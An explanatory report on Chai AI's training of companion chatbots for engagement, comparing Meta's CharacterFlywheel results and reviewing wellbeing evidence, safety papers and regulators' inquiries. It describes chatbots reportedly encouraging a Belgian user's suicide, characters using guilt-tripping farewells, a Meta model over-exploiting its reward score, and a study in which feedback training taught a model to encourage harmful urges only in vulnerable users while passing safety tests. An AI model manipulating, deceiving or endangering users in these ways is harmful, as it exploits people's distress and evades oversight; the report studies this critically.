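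Chai has also changed its training method. It now uses reinforcement learning to train the language model directly towards high-scoring replies, as it had planned in a blog post about its 2023 work. Chai AI names three versions of the method in its 2026 work: GRPO, GSPO and DAPO. In GRPO, a model writes several replies to the same message, and the training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. GSPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO. The company also has more hardware for this training. In March, Chai (2026) announced a cluster of more than 5,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training.

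Chai AI's claim that the model kept improving with ten times the compute is plausible, but the announcement doesn't name the measure that improved, which matters a lot when a company trains a model to raise a score.

### Meta's evidence

The fullest published comparison is CharacterFlywheel, which Nie and colleagues described in March 2026. Meta's researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and made 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested the first seven mostly inside the company and released the other eight to the public after the July 2024 launch. For each new version they ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and calculated confidence intervals.

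Seven of the eight public versions increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much. The largest gains over the previous version were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount. The amount measure counts only people who used the characters at all, so on its own it could rise just because light users left. Like Chai, Meta was testing its own product, and a week is too short to show day-30 retention. But Meta's test was much better designed and reported than those in Chai's blending paper.

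Version 12 was the one failure. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. Yet users barely changed how regularly they used the characters, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had given the new version a win rate of only 43.7%. The model had also started using far too many emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained it too hard on an unreliable score. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything over 65% as a warning.

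Their other results support Chai's emphasis on fast feedback. When they trained two models from the same starting point, the one trained on recent conversations was used 10.6% more than the one trained on older conversations. Their reward models also became outdated quickly, doing little better than chance on later batches of live conversations with raters. Switching to GRPO from an earlier method raised regularity by only 1.5%, so fresh data may have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

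Version 12 is the reason to be cautious about Chai AI's claim of continuous improvement. A rising reward model score could mean that conversations were getting better or that the model had learned to exploit the score. A rise in day-30 retention in a randomised test would be much stronger evidence that users preferred the resulting model.

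## Does training for engagement conflict with users' wellbeing?

The main criticism of training for engagement is that rewarding a model for replies and return visits rewards users' enjoyment and dependence equally. Dependence here means relying on a chatbot so heavily that it is hard to stop and the rest of life suffers. A Chai user who enjoys an hour of space adventure and comes back the next day may look the same in Chai's data as one who can't sleep without talking to a character and has stopped seeing friends, because both keep answering, seldom regenerate a reply and are still using the app a month later.

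This could matter even if very few users were prone to dependence. Suppose 1,000 people join the app and 100 of them would normally be active on day 30. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are prone to dependence, and two of them are among those 100. If a new model hooks all 20 and affects nobody else, 118 people will be active on day 30. An A/B test would show an 18% rise in retention, more than the 12% that Chai gained in 2023 by training on whether conversations continued. The example is extreme, and nobody has shown that Chai's gains came about this way, but Chai has published only averages, which can't rule it out.

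### A death in Belgium

In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man it called Pierre had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) also covers the story and includes the company's response. Pierre had become very anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from family and friends. His widow gave La Libre the chat logs, in which Eliza expressed love and jealousy and told him that his wife and children were dead. According to the widow and the logs, the chatbot also encouraged him to end his life. She believes he would still be alive if he had not talked to the chatbot.

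Chai's chatbots ran on a version of GPT-J, a model made by EleutherAI. Thomas Rialan, Chai's co-founder, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai therefore can't claim that Eliza's emotional manner simply came with the model.

Beauchamp said that once his team heard of the death, they "worked around the clock" on a feature that shows a helpful message under discussions of dangerous subjects, as Twitter and Instagram do. Vice tried the updated app and could still get very harmful replies by asking for them directly. Beauchamp also said that with millions of users "you see the entire spectrum of human behavior", including people who ask to marry their AI, and that Chai was working its hardest to minimise harm.

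Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, saw the attachment itself as the danger. He told the newspaper Le Soir that the case showed "an extremely strong emotional dependence" and that the conversations showed how little protection users had from the chatbot's dangers.

The case does not prove that engagement training caused the death. The public has seen only a small part of Pierre's conversation with Eliza and knows little about his earlier mental health. GPT-J might have written similar replies without any reward model, since a language model tends to continue a dark conversation in the same tone. But Pierre kept talking to Eliza for six weeks, so Chai's engagement measures would probably have counted him as a retained user on day 30 and recorded those weeks as a success.

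### Beauchamp's defence

Beauchamp argues that chatting is healthier than scrolling. He told Latent Space that after 40 minutes of TikTok he feels lazy and thinks he has achieved nothing, whereas someone talking to an AI is taking part and so feels no remorse afterwards. He thinks there is "something intrinsically healthy about interacting" that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube don't quite offer.

The distinction is plausible, since writing half of a story is more creative than watching videos. But Beauchamp's evidence is how he feels after using TikTok and how positively users talk about Chai. The company could test the claim by asking a random sample of users, a day later, whether they were glad they had spent time on the app. Active use isn't necessarily healthy either, since someone who types 150 messages may be in distress.

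As more direct evidence, Beauchamp says that users with eating disorders and depression have told Chai that the AI helps them. Outside research offers some support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, also cites short-term reductions in loneliness and a possible role in preventing suicide.

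It would be a mistake to dismiss the users who say Chai has helped them. But people who write to thank a company aren't a random sample of its customers, and those the app harmed may have stopped using it. Grateful users' stories also don't show whether training for engagement made the chatbot more helpful. A lonely person might benefit just as much from a chatbot that was good company for 20 minutes and then let the conversation end.

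Beauchamp says users can easily switch to a rival. If loyalty to any one app is as weak as he says, most users can't be very dependent on Chai. The argument is weaker for the few who are, because a rival app doesn't have the same character or the months of shared conversation. When Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A user could also move from Chai to Character.AI and remain just as dependent on chatbots.

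Defenders of companion apps can also object to the most obvious remedy, making chatbots refuse painful subjects. Someone who confides in a character and gets a stock refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. This is a good reason to let chatbots have difficult conversations, but not to choose their replies by what keeps the person talking. Chatbots that have these conversations also need to handle them much better than Eliza did.

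### What Chai's safety papers measured

In April 2023 Chai published a test of whether safer chatbots lose users (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*). The researchers assigned new users to one of five systems and compared retention after 30 days. The first system was GPT-J fine-tuned on literature, and the second was that model trained further on safer literature. The third and fourth were versions of the second trained on corrections that Chai's users had suggested to chatbots' replies. The third was trained on all the corrections, and the fourth only on those that passed a safety filter. The fifth was the third with a moderation layer that rejected unsafe messages in the live app.

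A separate program scored 10,000 replies from each system for safety. The retention figures are relative to the original model.

| System | Safety score | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | baseline |
| Safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer literature and filtered corrections | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer literature and all corrections | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with live moderation | 62.2% | +34.5% |

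The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because only the moderation differs. Retention was seven points higher with moderation. Yet it was seven points lower when the corrections were filtered before training, perhaps because the model had fewer examples to learn from. Lu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error. If the margins were like those in Chai's engagement experiment, about 4.5 points on each figure, a seven-point gap would be only just convincing.

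The result still suggests that a company can block some offensive content without driving users away, which removes one excuse for not doing so. But the paper measures "delight" by retention, so it can't show whether retention and wellbeing conflict. It also uses "safe" narrowly. The filter that chose the training data screened for hate, sexual content and violence, and the paper's list of categories does not include self-harm, although Chai published the paper soon after the Belgian case.

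That June, Chai described its wider precautions in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). The company says it tests each new character before release by running it through thousands of past conversations, and discards the character if a classifier finds the replies unsafe. It also screens images, lets users flag replies and keeps logs so that staff can investigate problems.

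To measure whether all this worked, the researchers counted words:

$$\text{unsafe share} = \frac{U}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of words in a day's conversations, and *U* is how many of them appear on a list of "not safe for work" words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share of listed words fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Lu and colleagues concluded that their model was safe to deploy.

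A word count can't support that conclusion. One of Eliza's reported messages to Pierre was "I feel that you love me more than her", which contains no word that such a list would catch. A character could improve the score while isolating someone from their family in gentle language. A user who mentioned suicide and got an excellent reply would make the score worse, since the count covers whole conversations. The measure may be reasonable for tracking swearing and explicit content, but it doesn't detect dependence.

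In 2025 Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai had stopped needing its safety test within a month because "the issue has been addressed". He had just been talking about swearing and content that isn't "family friendly", so the test may have covered no more than the word count did. Chai was trying out at least 100 new models a week at the time, which seems a good reason to keep testing.

### Goodbyes and vulnerable users

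A user's goodbye is a good place to look for a conflict, because the user has said they want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of very long ones. They then examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps, including Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and said goodbye. In 37% of cases the character responded with an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

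The 37% is an overall figure, so Chai's own rate may differ. The audit also can't show why the characters behaved this way. Vice found a "possessive girlfriend" character on Chai, and even without engagement training, a language model playing that part would probably object to a goodbye. Still, if users tend to answer such objections, a reward model trained on user replies will learn to score those objections higher.

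In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that when a chatbot replied manipulatively to a user's goodbye, engagement afterwards increased by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. This is direct evidence against treating longer conversations as better, as Chai did with its main training label in 2023.

However, the same experiments also offer some support for Beauchamp's position. Manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and to speak badly of it. If they did stop, a company that trained for return visits would have a reason to let users leave politely, while one that trained for conversation length would not. Chai's 2023 experiment had already shown that retention and conversation length do not always rise together. Retention is therefore probably the safer target for most people,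 although it offers little protection to someone who feels manipulated and returns anyway.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. They cite Chai's 2023 paper as an example of companies already retraining on feedback from real users. In their own experiments, they repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by AI models.

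In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, and gave it a good rating if it encouraged the urge. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds. The researchers then made most users prefer sound advice, leaving as few as 2% who gave good ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise this minority from hints in their background, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On an app with two million daily users, 2% would be 40,000 people.

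The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and flattery. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results cast doubt on the idea that a company can solve safety in a month and then stop using the test.

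The experiment differs from Chai's training in important ways. Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into their simulated users, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real people give less obvious clues. The experiment also rewarded ratings rather than return visits. Chai's 2023 method of selecting among drafts left much less room for a new strategy to develop, though the reinforcement learning Chai uses now is closer to the experiment.

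### Harm that builds up slowly

A reward model or safety filter that judges one reply at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of whether chatbots amplify delusional language, warns that individually harmless replies can reinforce a harmful pattern. When the researchers scored the user's latest message for signs of delusion and gave the score to the chatbot, the increase in delusional language slowed or reversed in several families of models. Chai could try something similar for distress, and then check whether its users felt better.

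Hours of use can't replace a direct measure of users' wellbeing. In a randomised trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes. They write that "high usage alone cannot explain the psychosocial outcomes of chatbot use", because the behaviour of the user and the chatbot also matters. They cite earlier work on Replika in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they must look after, sometimes with harmful results for their mental health. Two people could each spend 90 minutes a day on Chai and be affected very differently. To find out how its chatbots affect users, the company would have to ask them, preferably in an A/B test that compared a model trained for engagement with one that wasn't.

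### What officials have asked Chai

US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp on 2 April 2025 to ask what safety measures Chai had used and how well they had worked, what data it trained on, who was responsible for safety, and how it looked after staff who dealt with disturbing material (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). They were especially worried about children and about unearned trust in chatbots. The letter also cites average use of about 60 to 90 minutes a day, which Beauchamp had presented as a strength.

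The senators sent similar letters to the makers of Character.AI and Replika. Character.AI said it was in contact with their offices, while Chai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025). Chai doesn't appear to have published an answer since.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned Chai and ten other companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Chai, asking them to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), lists several deaths but doesn't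 connect any of them with Chai.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to require Chai and three other companies to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Chai had 6.5 trust and safety staff, including engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on that work. Chai had no robust age checks and took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. It also did not say that it reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

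The report is confusing about how Chai handled self-harm. It lists among its key findings that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, but it also records Chai's statement that a different model took over in these cases and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety did not test the companies' answers, so it isn't clear what a user in danger would have seen. Either way, this was more than two years after Beauchamp announced a crisis feature in response to Pierre's death.

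Chai reported some serious precautions. It said that it tried to break each model's safeguards before release and regularly afterwards, removed harmful material from its training data, and penalised "toxic outputs" during fine-tuning. But it chose not to use sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text expresses positive or negative feelings. Chai called this unsuitable for fiction, which is a reasonable objection because a good tragedy would be flagged constantly. Instead, it tried to detect users' intentions, such as self-harm. That could identify someone in an explicit crisis, but probably not someone who was slowly giving up the rest of their life to talk to a character.

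Chai told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that it had ended free access in the country as of 8 March 2026. Australians can still download the app, but eSafety says they must now buy a subscription before they can chat. The regulator welcomed the change, which should keep out many children. It also limits Chai's Australian service to paying users, whom the company has the most reason to keep.
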